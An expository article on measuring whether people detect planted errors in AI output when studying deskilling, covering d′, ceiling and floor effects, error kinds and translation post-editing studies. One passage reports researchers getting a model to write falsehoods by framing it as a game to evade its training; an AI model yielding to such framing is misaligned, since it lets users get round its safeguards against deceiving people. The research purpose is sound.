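# Choosing which AI errors to use when testing whether people can spot them

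## What planted errors measure in a study of skill loss

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a machine to do the work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as the atrophy, through long disuse, of an ability the learner already had. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to step in when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to current AI systems.

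Evidence that AI has this effect on skilled people is still thin. The best-known field study, of doctors performing colonoscopies, remains contested (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. But the trial measured how people pick up a skill rather than the loss of an existing one, a limit that *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) also notes.

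### Why researchers test error spotting

People are usually expected to catch AI systems' mistakes, and many say they check for them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. European law also relies on human checkers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to detect its anomalies and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The main deadline for such systems has moved to December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

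Checking AI output may require the same skill that people stop practising when they use AI. Anthropic (2025), an AI company, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It calls this problem the "paradox of supervision", because supervising its model Claude takes the coding skills that may atrophy when Claude writes the code. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of the job had shifted to reviewing and revising code. If the remaining human task is to catch the AI's errors, a study of skill loss has good reason to test that task directly. To do so, the researcher shows people AI output containing errors the researcher already knows about (error probes) and records which ones they notice.

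A poor result has several possible explanations, and Gan and Gan separate three of them. The reviewer's competence may have deteriorated. The reviewer may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Or the reviewer may have stopped following the work closely enough to know what is going on. An accountant with automation bias might notice that a total looks wrong but assume the software is right, while one who has lost the skill would not notice. Both let the error through, so a count of missed errors can't distinguish the two causes. It would help to present the same errors to some people as a human colleague's work, because deference to a machine could not then explain a miss.

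### A test with ten answers

Suppose a researcher collects ten AI answers to nutrition questions, verifies all ten, and then rewrites five so that each contains one false statement. These false statements are planted errors, meaning error probes that the researcher wrote or inserted on purpose. A reader then goes through the ten answers without outside help and flags whatever looks wrong.

The detection rate, also called the hit rate, is the share of items with errors that the reader flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reader flags. A reader who flags four of five items with errors and one of five correct items has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

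The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are not much use without each other. A reader who flags all ten answers has a detection rate of 100%, even without reading them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, write in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that scoring only the hits rewards suspicion. Their remedy is to place true but surprising statements beside the errors and mark candidates down for changing the true ones.

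Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of picking out a faint signal from noise, combines the two rates. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the human monitoring of AI systems in just these terms. The theory assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader flags anything above a personal threshold. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is the reader's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

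d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84. For the reader above, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. A d′ of zero means the reader flags wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

d′ can't be calculated directly for the reader who flagged everything, because z of 100% is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds one half to the number of flags and one to the number of items. Both rates then become 5.5 out of 6, and d′ is zero, as it should be. On such a short test, however, the correction also lowers the first reader's d′ from 1.68 to 1.35 and limits even a perfect reader to 2.77. Gan and Gan calculate that d′ estimated from 100 wrong and 100 right cases has a standard error of about 0.25 in their example. By the same approximation,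 the first reader's 1.68, based on ten answers, has a standard error of roughly 0.9, which is far too large to tell whether one person has got worse. A real study needs many more items or has to pool the results of many people.

### Suspicion that looks like skill

The threshold can change while sensitivity stays the same. In an organisation simulated by Gan and Gan, reviewers detect 50.0% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5% and 78.9% if they tolerate a rate of 20%, but their ability to tell wrong from right is the same in both cases. Overall accuracy can also hide the change, which is the concern of *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026). On the ten-answer test, a reader with four hits and one false alarm judges eight answers correctly, and so does a more suspicious reader with five hits and two false alarms.

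Research on fake news has already run into this problem. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. Early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, which researchers took as a sign that it worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, report that two of them re-analysed the data with signal detection methods and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

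One of the two exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which players seemed to discriminate better after the game. But everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, discrimination averaged 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Their sample was much smaller, and they accept that a larger one might have shown some improvement. Even so, the apparent gain in the first study may well have come from the choice of headlines.

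In a study of deskilling, people may catch fewer planted errors for reasons other than lost skill. Suppose that people who have used an AI for a year catch fewer than they did at the start. If their false alarms have also fallen, they may only have become more trusting. That would still matter to anyone who depends on their checking, but they would need to change their habits, not retrain. And if the second batch of errors was harder than the first, the people may not have changed at all. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a protocol for testing what people can do after AI assistance ends, and states that a difference between two uncalibrated sets of items does not measure skill loss.

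### Ceiling and floor

Even a perfectly matched pair of tests will miss a change in skill if the errors are too easy or too hard to spot. Scores are then so close to the maximum (at the ceiling) or the minimum (at the floor) that a change in skill can hardly show.

The formula for d′ shows how much the difficulty of the errors can matter. Suppose a year of relying on AI lowers a reader's sensitivity (d′) by one unit, while their false-alarm rate stays at 5%. If the errors are so obvious that d′ starts at 5, the detection rate falls from 99.96% to 99.1%, which nobody would notice in a test of ordinary length. If the errors are harder and d′ starts at 2, the same loss lowers the detection rate from 64% to 26%, which the test would reveal.

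The floor for detection is usually above zero, because a reader who cannot tell wrong answers from right ones will still flag some of both, at the same rate. A detection rate of 5% with a false-alarm rate of 5% shows no ability to spot the errors, and someone who scores at that level before using AI cannot score meaningfully worse afterwards.

Ratings of the correct items can hit a limit too. In the other *Bad News* study that seemed to show better discrimination, the researchers made up the false headlines but took the true ones from stories with extensive press coverage. Readers rated the true headlines as close to fully reliable before they played the game, which left no room to measure any change. Trattner advises running a pilot to check for ceiling and floor effects before the main study. For research on skill loss, the pilot has to use people with about the same training as the study's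 participants, since an error that is too hard for a student may be trivial for a specialist.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Natural errors, which an AI system makes in ordinary operation, are the ones people will meet at work. But a test can include only those that someone has already found, and they may be too rare to fill it. When natural errors are scarce, Gan and Gan recommend planting errors of a known class in otherwise verified cases. They warn that the result then measures detection of the classes the researcher planted.

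To plant errors, Peh and colleagues first told an AI model to state a falsehood about the test materials. It refused in all five attempts, sometimes with an explanation that revealed the planned error. They now let the model write its draft, then insert the errors with code, copying types that are common in machine-written summaries, such as a claim the source does not contain. They also found that when their model had both a draft and the source document, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A participant with a second AI window open could therefore score very well without any skill.

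An inserted error may also fit poorly with the text around it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model wrote contradictions into research papers. Human raters audited 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% did not cohere with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reader could catch some of them by noticing the awkward fit, without understanding the science. That would raise the detection rate for a reason unrelated to the skill being studied.

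The kind of error planted can matter as much as how well it is made. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test made only of inserted mistakes would have missed this shared weakness. Because the study tested AI systems, its results don't directly measure how well people spot errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

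Half of the answers in the ten-answer test are also wrong, and few people would keep using an AI that made mistakes that often. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the share of cancerous cells rose, misses fell and false alarms increased, even though the researchers had told the students the proportions in advance. Spotting a false sentence is a different task from sorting cells, but a test with so many planted errors probably overstates how many the same people would catch in ordinary work.

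### Four kinds of error

Most tests of error spotting use a small range of mistakes. Four invented examples show how much the demands on the reader can vary.

A blatant mistake contradicts something nearly everybody knows. For example, an AI's summary of European history might give 1814 as the year the First World War began. A reader needs only general knowledge and a little attention to catch it.

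A fluent false statement reads just like a true one. Suppose an AI explains clearly and politely that patients should take the antibiotic tetracycline with a glass of milk to protect the stomach. Milk hinders absorption of the drug, but readers can't tell from the wording that the advice is wrong. They have to know the pharmacology already or look it up.

The claim attached to an invented citation may be true. Suppose an AI supports a sensible remark about sleep and memory by citing "Harlow and Brandt, 2017", with a journal and page numbers, but no such article exists. An expert on sleep might well overlook the citation, while a librarian who knows nothing about the subject could expose it in a minute by searching for the title.

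Work can appear to function despite a hidden flaw in logic or security. For example, suppose an AI writes code for a login page that lets every ordinary user log in but pastes whatever they type straight into a database command. An attacker who types a fragment of such a command can get in without a password. Ordinary use doesn't expose this flaw, so the reader has to follow the code and imagine somebody trying to abuse it.

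A person could be very good at one of these and very bad at another, and a researcher can't easily put them on one scale of difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another benchmark for machine checkers, plants mathematical, numerical, citation and general errors at three levels, from subtle to blatant. It cautions that a level may not mean the same difficulty across types of error.

Educational testing met a similar problem decades ago. Peh and colleagues recount that, in research on performance tests, how well a person did on one task only weakly predicted how well they did on another, so a score depended heavily on which tasks the person got. In a test of error spotting, d′ removes the effect of general suspicion, but it still depends on which errors the researcher picks. Cruder errors can raise it just as greater skill can. To use such a score as evidence of deskilling, a researcher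 has to know how much of it reflects the reader's skill and how much reflects the choice of errors.

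## Slightly false and grossly false answers

A researcher can see how much a score depends on the errors by keeping the question the same and changing only how false the answer is. Nahar, Seo and colleagues did this in January 2024 for *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), using answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

### Two false answers from one true one

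The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, many of which invite a popular misconception. For each question, the researchers had the model write a true answer of two or three sentences, which they checked against other sources. They then asked the model to make the answer false, and presented the task as a game it would win by producing false content to get around its training against writing falsehoods.

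The researchers asked for "subtle fabrications", such as a changed detail, in the first false version and "substantial and noticeable fabrications" in the second. Both versions were supposed to stay believable. The paper calls them minor and major "hallucinations", the usual word for false content from a language model, although they are planted errors that the researchers requested.

One question asked how Napoleon's height compared with the average man's in his time. The true answer gives his height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, "slightly below the average height for adult males". The minor version gives 5 feet 4 inches, "notably shorter than the average adult male of his era", and adds that people called him "Little Corporal" because he was so small. In the major version, he is 7 feet 2 inches tall and "towered over the average adult male of his time". Another question asked what colour the sun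 is when seen from space. The true answer is white. The minor version says pale violet, and the major version says neon green and claims that space agencies keep this secret.

The participants were 419 adults in the United States who were recruited online. Each read 18 questions with answers (six true, six with minor falsehoods and six with major ones) and rated every answer from 1, "completely inaccurate", to 5, "completely accurate". Of these participants, 212 saw a warning with every answer. Across all participants, the average rating was 3.99 for true answers, 3.21 for minor falsehoods and 2.43 for major ones. Since 3 on this scale means "unsure", participants on average leaned slightly towards believing the minor falsehoods.

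### From ratings to detection rates

When people rate an answer's accuracy instead of flagging it as false, the researcher has to decide how to count a rating of 3, since the person has neither accepted nor rejected the answer. Nahar and colleagues counted a false answer as detected only if the person rated it 1 or 2. Applying the same rule to the true answers in their figures gives the false-alarm rate.

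| Answer | Warning | Mean rating | Rated inaccurate | Unsure | Rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 3.98 | 8.6% | 18.9% | 72.5% |
| True | Yes | 4.00 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 72.1% |
| Minor falsehood | No | 3.29 | 25.3% | 24.6% | 50.1% |
| Minor falsehood | Yes | 3.13 | 31.8% | 22.5% | 45.8% |
| Major falsehood | No | 2.56 | 48.4% | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Major falsehood | Yes | 2.30 | 57.4% | 19.9% | 22.7% |

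The unwarned group detected 25.3% of minor falsehoods and 48.4% of major ones. The baseline for these rates is the group's own false-alarm rate of 8.6%, so the group had some ability to spot even the minor falsehoods. The paper describes the rates as near or below chance because it uses a baseline of 40%. A person clicking at random would score 40%, since two of the five points on the scale count as correct. The group's d′ is about 0.70 for minor falsehoods and 1.32 for major ones, but these values are rough because they come from rates pooled over many people and questions.

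If "unsure" counted as a flag, detection of minor falsehoods would double to about 50% and false alarms would more than triple to about 28%, but the d′ for minor falsehoods would fall only slightly, to 0.59. Two studies that use different rules to turn ratings into detection rates could therefore report very different rates for equally able readers. Comparing d′ instead would mostly correct for this.

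The participants also never had to point out what was wrong, so their ratings don't show why they doubted an answer, and no formula can fix that. A reader who gives a 2 to the answer that says Napoleon was 5-foot-4 may know his real height, or may know nothing about it and doubt the story about the nickname.

Participants could press a "dislike" button before rating an answer's accuracy. They disliked 10% of true answers, 28% of minor falsehoods and 48% of major ones, which is fairly close to the detection rates from the ratings. Disliking an answer is closer to what people do in ordinary use than rating its accuracy, though a dislike may also mean that the answer was dull or unhelpful.

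### Who decides what is minor

The model's instructions defined a major falsehood as a noticeable one, so the fact that readers noticed major falsehoods more often largely confirmed that the model had followed its instructions. The researchers used two language models to help check that neither false version still implied the true one, but they didn't report having independent judges grade how hard each falsehood was to spot. The size of the gap is more informative than its direction. With the same questions and readers, switching from the minor falsehood to the major one nearly doubled the detection rate.

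The versions also differ in ways other than their distance from the truth. The neon-green sun comes with a story about secretive space agencies, which a reader might distrust without knowing what colour the sun is. In the minor Napoleon answer, he is 5 feet 4, which people may find more convincing than the true figure because many already believe he was tiny. The violet sun is also labelled "minor", but no popular belief supports it, so the two answers probably differ considerably in how plausible they seem to an ordinary reader.

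The label also doesn't measure severity, meaning the harm an error does if it is missed. The paper describes its false versions as varying in severity, but its instructions vary how noticeable the errors are. Some of the questions are about what to do when someone has a seizure, or what happens to someone who swallows powdered glass. A small, believable change to one of those answers could do much more harm than the claim that Napoleon was a giant.

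### Warnings

The warning was adapted from the one ChatGPT displayed at the time: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". It lowered the ratings of both kinds of falsehood but did not reliably change the ratings of true answers. Detection rose by 6.5 percentage points for minor falsehoods and by 9 points for major ones, while false alarms stayed about the same. d′ rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for minor falsehoods and from 1.32 to 1.59 for major ones. Unlike most players of *Bad News*, the warned readers seem to have become better at telling true from false, not just more suspicious.

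Whether the warning worked better against gross falsehoods depends on the measure. It lowered their average rating by 0.26 points, compared with 0.16 for minor ones, but the gains in d′ were nearly equal. Even the unwarned group had learned at the start that a machine wrote the texts and that some might be false, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a reminder beside every answer.

The small-print warning couldn't have taught readers facts such as Napoleon's height, so the warned readers presumably read more carefully or made better use of what they already knew. If so, the unwarned group missed some errors through inattention rather than lack of ability. This matters for a study of skill loss that tests people a year apart. If the test copies the AI product they use, and that product adds or drops a warning between tests, their scores could change even though their skill has not.

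Later work suggests that a warning's wording and placement matter. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A basic label identifying it as an AI made no measurable difference. More explicit labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Those conversations contained bad advice rather than planted false facts, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

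Marking the doubtful sentence itself is a stronger kind of help. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI answers about fictional companies, some with planted errors, and a quiz on the facts. Participants could open the source documents with a click. They got 78.1% of the quiz questions right without any marking, 84.4% when software highlighted suspect sentences in one colour, and 87.5% when it used different colours for claims that contradicted the source and claims the source didn't support. The study was small and did not vary how gross the errors were. Highlights also show readers where errors may be, so a test of skill loss that included them would partly measure the software.

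### Searching the web and thinking hard

Most people who doubt an answer can look it up. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects people's judgments, using 560 participants and the same three grades of answer. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw a fixed set of search results for each question, and a third could run its own searches. Everyone rated the accuracy of the answers and their own confidence in each rating.

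Running their own searches and being given a ready-made list of results both led people to rate false answers as less accurate. Only those who ran their own searches also rated true answers as more accurate, and they were more confident overall than either of the other groups.

The group without search rated both minor and major falsehoods as more accurate than the corresponding group did in the 2024 experiment. Errors labeled "minor" or "major" can therefore differ between studies in how hard they are to spot, even when closely related teams use the same labels.

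The researchers also measured "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People with a high need for cognition rated major falsehoods as less accurate than other people did (p = 0.016). The two groups' ratings of true answers and minor falsehoods did not reliably differ.

If the two groups had been heavy users of AI and people who avoid it, a researcher who used only minor falsehoods would have reported that the groups did equally well, while one who used only major falsehoods would have reported a gap. Both could accurately describe their study as a test of whether people notice AI errors.

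There are at least two plausible reasons for the pattern. The first is that thinking hard helps only when the reader already knows something relevant. Anyone who stops to consider a 7-foot-2 emperor can work out that they would have heard about him, but reflection won't tell them whether the right figure is 5 feet 4 or 5 feet 6.5.

The second is a floor effect. The unwarned readers in 2024 detected only 25% of minor falsehoods. If their sensitivity had halved and their false alarms had stayed the same, detection would have fallen from 25% to about 16% for minor falsehoods and from 48% to about 24% for major ones. A study of ordinary size would be more likely to pick up the larger drop. So the lack of a reliable difference on minor falsehoods doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good at spotting them.

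Gross errors don't always make the better test. Need for cognition is a disposition, while a study of deskilling is usually about knowledge or practised judgement. If the groups had been historians and laypeople, nearly everyone might have rejected the giant Napoleon, and the difference between the groups might have appeared only on the slightly false version. The size of the error has to suit both the readers and the ability the researcher expects them to lose.

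### Changing the kind of false word

Errors can also differ in kind. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded the brain activity of 27 people with scalp electrodes as they checked descriptions of pictures. The errors were natural ones that a small AI model had made when describing the pictures. Some sentences named an object that wasn't in the picture (an entity error). Others gave an object the wrong number, state or action (an attribute error), or got the relation between objects wrong.

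Participants looked at a picture for six seconds and then read a sentence one word at a time, at three quarters of a second per word. They then judged whether the sentence matched the picture. They detected 90.9% of relation errors, 89.3% of entity errors and 86.2% of attribute errors, but the differences were not statistically significant.

These rates are far higher than those for minor or even major falsehoods in the 2024 experiment, largely because the task was different. Each item was a single sentence, displayed so that people had to look at every word, including the wrong one. People knew they had to compare the sentence with the picture. Everything they needed had been on the screen a few seconds earlier, whereas a reader of the Napoleon answer had to know his height already.

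The participants were also biased toward calling sentences false. Their accuracy over all 120 sentences, half of them true, was only 84.3%, which implies that they wrongly rejected about one true sentence in five. Their sensitivity (d′) was roughly 2. If they had kept that sensitivity but wrongly rejected true sentences at the 2024 readers' lower rate, they would have caught about 75% of the errors.

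The similarity between the three kinds of error may be partly due to how the researchers chose them. They picked sentences from the model's descriptions that "clearly contained" a hallucination. That was sensible for a brain-recording study, but it removed the hard cases of every kind. Attribute errors in general could be much harder to spot than entity errors, and this test would not show it. The set also included only 13 relation errors.

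The recordings bear on whether people who miss an error fail to notice it or notice it but defer to the machine. Words that people correctly identified as wrong produced stronger responses than accurate words, starting within about a tenth of a second. Responses to wrong words that people missed did not differ reliably from responses to accurate words, which fits a failure to notice. But each person missed only about seven errors, too few for a clear average. One later response, which researchers associate with fitting a word's meaning to its context, did not differ reliably between missed and caught errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may have registered some of the missed errors without becoming aware of them.

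The kind of error greatly affected how often people spotted it in an experiment that included omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI explanation each, in which the AI justified a moral verdict on a pictured situation. They asked directly whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, so no ratings had to be converted into flags. People flagged 69.0% of explanations with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations.

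When an answer leaves out a step, it contains no wrong word for the reader to notice. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have thought the step too obvious to state, and so would not have considered its absence an error.

The same participants rated their agreement with the AI's verdict on a seven-point scale. Average agreement was 4.21 after a sound explanation and 4.00 after one with a missing step. People flagged the explanations with a missing step more than twice as often as sound ones, but a reader can spot a hole in the reasoning and still think the verdict is right. Researchers who had collected only the agreement ratings could easily have concluded that hardly anyone noticed the omissions.

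## Machine translation before and after neural networks

The errors in machine translation changed when Google launched a new translation system in 2016, without any researcher arranging it, whereas the researchers in the Napoleon experiment decided how false each answer would be. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, used the new system to repeat an experiment he had run with the old one in 2014.

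The old system used statistical translation, which pieces a sentence together from short phrases found in earlier translations. Its mistakes tend to be visible as untranslated words, clumsy literal phrases or broken grammar. The new system used neural translation, where a neural network processes the whole sentence before producing a translation, so the result usually reads well even when its meaning differs from the original.

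Translation researchers distinguish errors of fluency from errors of meaning, also called errors of accuracy or adequacy. A reader can notice a fluency error from the translation alone. Finding an error of meaning usually requires comparing the translation with the original and understanding both. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study of trust in machine translation, calls a translation "misleading" if it is fluent but wrong. It notes that neural systems can even produce fluent text unrelated to the original when they have too little training data or the subject is unfamiliar.

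### One text, two systems

Students in Japan received a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs from the English Wikipedia alongside Google's Japanese translation and had to correct the translation, a task known as post-editing. They had a week to finish it at home as part of an exam. The 2014 group had 43 students from two universities, and the 2017 group had 28 from Kansai University. Both groups had good but not expert English and had taken a practical translation course that included a little post-editing.

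Yamada used natural errors. He graded those in each raw translation as major or minor, then counted how many of the major errors each student corrected.

| | Statistical system (2014) | Neural system (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the raw translation | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the raw translation | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
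| Share of major errors corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Lowest and highest share for one student | 41% and 93% | 40% and 90% |

The students changed less of the neural translation, but they didn't find the work easier. On average, they rated the effort at 79% of what translating from scratch would have taken, compared with 75% in 2014, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) likewise found no significant difference in editing time between the two kinds of system when 25 professionals and 27 students corrected translations from English into Spanish.

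### A better text and a lower score

The 2017 students left fewer than half as many major errors in their translations, but they corrected a smaller share of the major errors they were given. Both can happen if the new system mostly removed errors that students would have corrected anyway.

Suppose a raw translation contains 20 easy errors, which students correct 90% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which they correct half the time. On average, they will correct 23 of the 30 errors, or 77%, and leave seven. A new system then makes only four easy errors and six hard ones. If students correct each kind at the same rate as before, they will correct an average of 6.6 of these 10 errors, or 66%, and leave 3.4. These invented numbers come close to the real ones without any change in the students' skill or in the difficulty of individual errors.

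The real figures are consistent with this explanation. The neural translation had 21 fewer major errors, but the students left only 3.7 fewer uncorrected. On balance, students had already been correcting about 17 of the 21 errors that the new system avoided.

If the same people had taken both tests, with three years of regular AI use in between, the fall from 78% to 68% could easily have been mistaken for deskilling. This is a reason to use the same errors in every session. Counting the errors left in the final text would also mislead, because the 2017 students would seem to have improved when much of the improvement came from the machine.

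### Are human-like errors harder to spot?

Yamada thinks the neural system's errors were harder to correct because they resembled the students' own. He also had the students translate a text themselves, and 42% of their errors distorted the content. The neural system's errors followed roughly the same pattern as the students', whereas the statistical system made many errors that people easily detect, such as untranslated words and faulty syntax. If he is right, people are poor at checking a machine that makes the same kinds of errors they do.

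For example, in the original, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer" after Apple had failed to deliver a new operating system. The neural translation into Japanese has him moving to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. It reads naturally, and most students left it alone. A student who misunderstood "turned to" in the original would have had no reason to correct it.

This sentence accounted for 38% of the errors that remained after the students' corrections, and another accounted for 14%. The same two sentences were also the worst in 2014, when the statistical system translated them, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the English, regardless of the system used. Yamada attributes both failures to the students' limited command of English.

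A more direct test would compare how often people correct different kinds of error in the same translation. Yamada doesn't report this, but Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) do in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*. They had 20 Spanish-speaking students correct ChatGPT's translation of a short German news report on inflation. The students corrected all seven errors in matters such as number formatting and all five errors of style. They corrected ten of 20 errors in terminology, two of five in meaning and three of 14 in verb tense. Many of the tense errors involved a past tense that didn't fit the period the report was describing, which a reader could miss if the sentence sounded fine by itself.

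The pattern supports the idea that surface errors are easier to catch, but the numbers are small. All the errors came from versions of one 127-word text, and the count includes the same mistake once for each student who faced it. Eight of the 20 students contributed nothing to the count, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those students had worked well or hardly at all.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, give some further support with a comparison of three neural systems that translated English research abstracts into French. DeepL produced the best raw translations, but the best corrected ones started from Systran's output. These averaged 89.7 points out of 100, compared with 84.5 for those that started from DeepL's. About a quarter of DeepL's errors affected meaning, compared with about a tenth of Systran's. If editors tend to miss errors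 of meaning, a rougher translation with fewer of them could be the better starting point. But the scores come from only 24 machine translations across the three systems, so a few difficult abstracts could have produced the gap.

People can notice errors of terminology and accuracy in a translation, as well as problems with how it sounds. In *Evaluative Judgement in Teaching AI-based Translation* (2026), a classroom study, 19 of 22 student reports mentioned terminology errors in AI translations, 15 mentioned errors of accuracy, and 14 mentioned problems of fluency or style. The reports don't show which kind of error is easier to find, because they don't count the errors students missed.

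Differences other than the kind of error could also explain Yamada's result. The two groups were different people, and they may not have been equally careful even though their English scores were similar. Students who had heard how good the new system was may also have trusted it more. The journal of Japan's translation federation called its launch the "Google NMT Shock".

The study's largest weakness is that the neural translation had only ten major errors, so each one accounts for ten percentage points of the correction rate. If the 2017 text had contained one easy error in place of one that nobody corrected, the whole drop in that rate could have disappeared. Testing more students would not have helped, since they would all have seen the same ten errors. Yamada recommends using several texts. His abstract describes the correction rate as poorer with the neural system, but his conclusion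 lists it among the measures that showed no significant difference, and he reports no statistical test of it.

The experiment is therefore some evidence that the errors left by the better system were harder for these students on average, but much weaker evidence that they were harder because they resembled human errors.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

Students were scored on whether they corrected an error, not just whether they noticed it. The second difficult sentence says that Jobs was credited as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but in the neural translation he "became a member" as an executive producer. Students edited this sentence more than average, and some changed the verb to say that he had invested money. Yamada infers that they had seen the problem but couldn't solve it, although elsewhere he writes that few students detected it. If they did see it, they failed to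 correct this error but would have succeeded in a test that only asked them to flag it.

Eye movements offer one way to separate noticing an error from correcting it. *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT* (Schaeffer, 2022) compared 30 professional translators employed by the European Union with 30 students. Both groups corrected single sentences that contained either one error from a neural system or none. People's first look at a wrong word that they went on to correct differed in length from their first look at a correct word. The size of this early effect did not reliably depend on the translator's competence. Competence did affect how the first look related to the time people took to start typing a correction.

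If that holds more widely, a test based on corrections could show that people have become worse at fixing errors even when they still notice them as well as before. But Schaeffer counted an error as recognised only if the person corrected it, so the finding doesn't show whether professionals and students fail to notice the same share of errors.

A simpler method is to separate the errors people left untouched from those they changed without correcting. Minder and colleagues did this for two groups of editors, 16 specialists in language technology and four people from the translation field. The specialists corrected 72% of the machine's errors and the translators 54%. Both groups changed about 9% of the errors without correcting them. Nearly all of the gap came from untouched errors, which made up 19% of the specialists' total and 37% of the translators'.

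Knowledge of the subject probably helped the specialists see that something was wrong. But the researchers also encouraged them to edit translations of their own papers, and an author knows what the abstract is supposed to say. Post-editors may also have noticed some errors and left them, since professional guidelines tell them to make only necessary changes.

A correction rate also omits changes to text that was already correct. The students in the inflation study replaced a correct phrase with an incorrect one 28 times and with another correct one 37 times. The first kind of change resembles a false alarm, but the second may only reflect a preference for different wording, so counting both as false alarms would make translators look more suspicious than they are. Ordinary post-editing therefore doesn't give a researcher the reliable false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

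### Planted errors for professional translators

Planting the errors avoids part of this problem, because the researcher can choose mistakes that no competent translator would defend as a matter of taste. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) inserted 13 critical errors, such as a removed negation, swapped numbers and corrupted acronyms, into neural translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. They gave the texts to 24 professional translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch.

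Six of the translators saw plain text. The others saw highlights on passages that might be wrong, based on other translators' edits, a trained error detector or the translation model's own uncertainty. Translators without highlights edited 44% of the critical errors, while those with highlights edited 60% to 63%, depending on the type of highlight. Sarti and colleagues put the gain at 16 to 20 percentage points. Most of the translators still said afterwards that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

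These averages combine very different errors. All six translators without highlights edited a passage that contained added material, but only one edited a pair of swapped numbers. All six missed three of the four corrupted acronyms.

The benefit of highlighting also depended on the error. For the four acronyms, the average share edited rose from 4% without highlights to between 29% and 46% with them. For the other nine errors, it rose from 61% to between 70% and 74%. Including more acronyms in the test would have made highlighting look more useful, and leaving them out would have roughly halved the gain. With six translators in each condition, the figures for any single error are very rough.

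One of the medical abstracts reported "no significant differences" between diagnoses. Sarti and colleagues deleted the "no", which reversed the finding but left the sentence fluent. Half of the translators who saw no highlights edited the sentence. Among those who saw highlights, a third edited it under two of the highlighting methods, and half did under the other.

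## Wrong diagnoses from a fluent assistant

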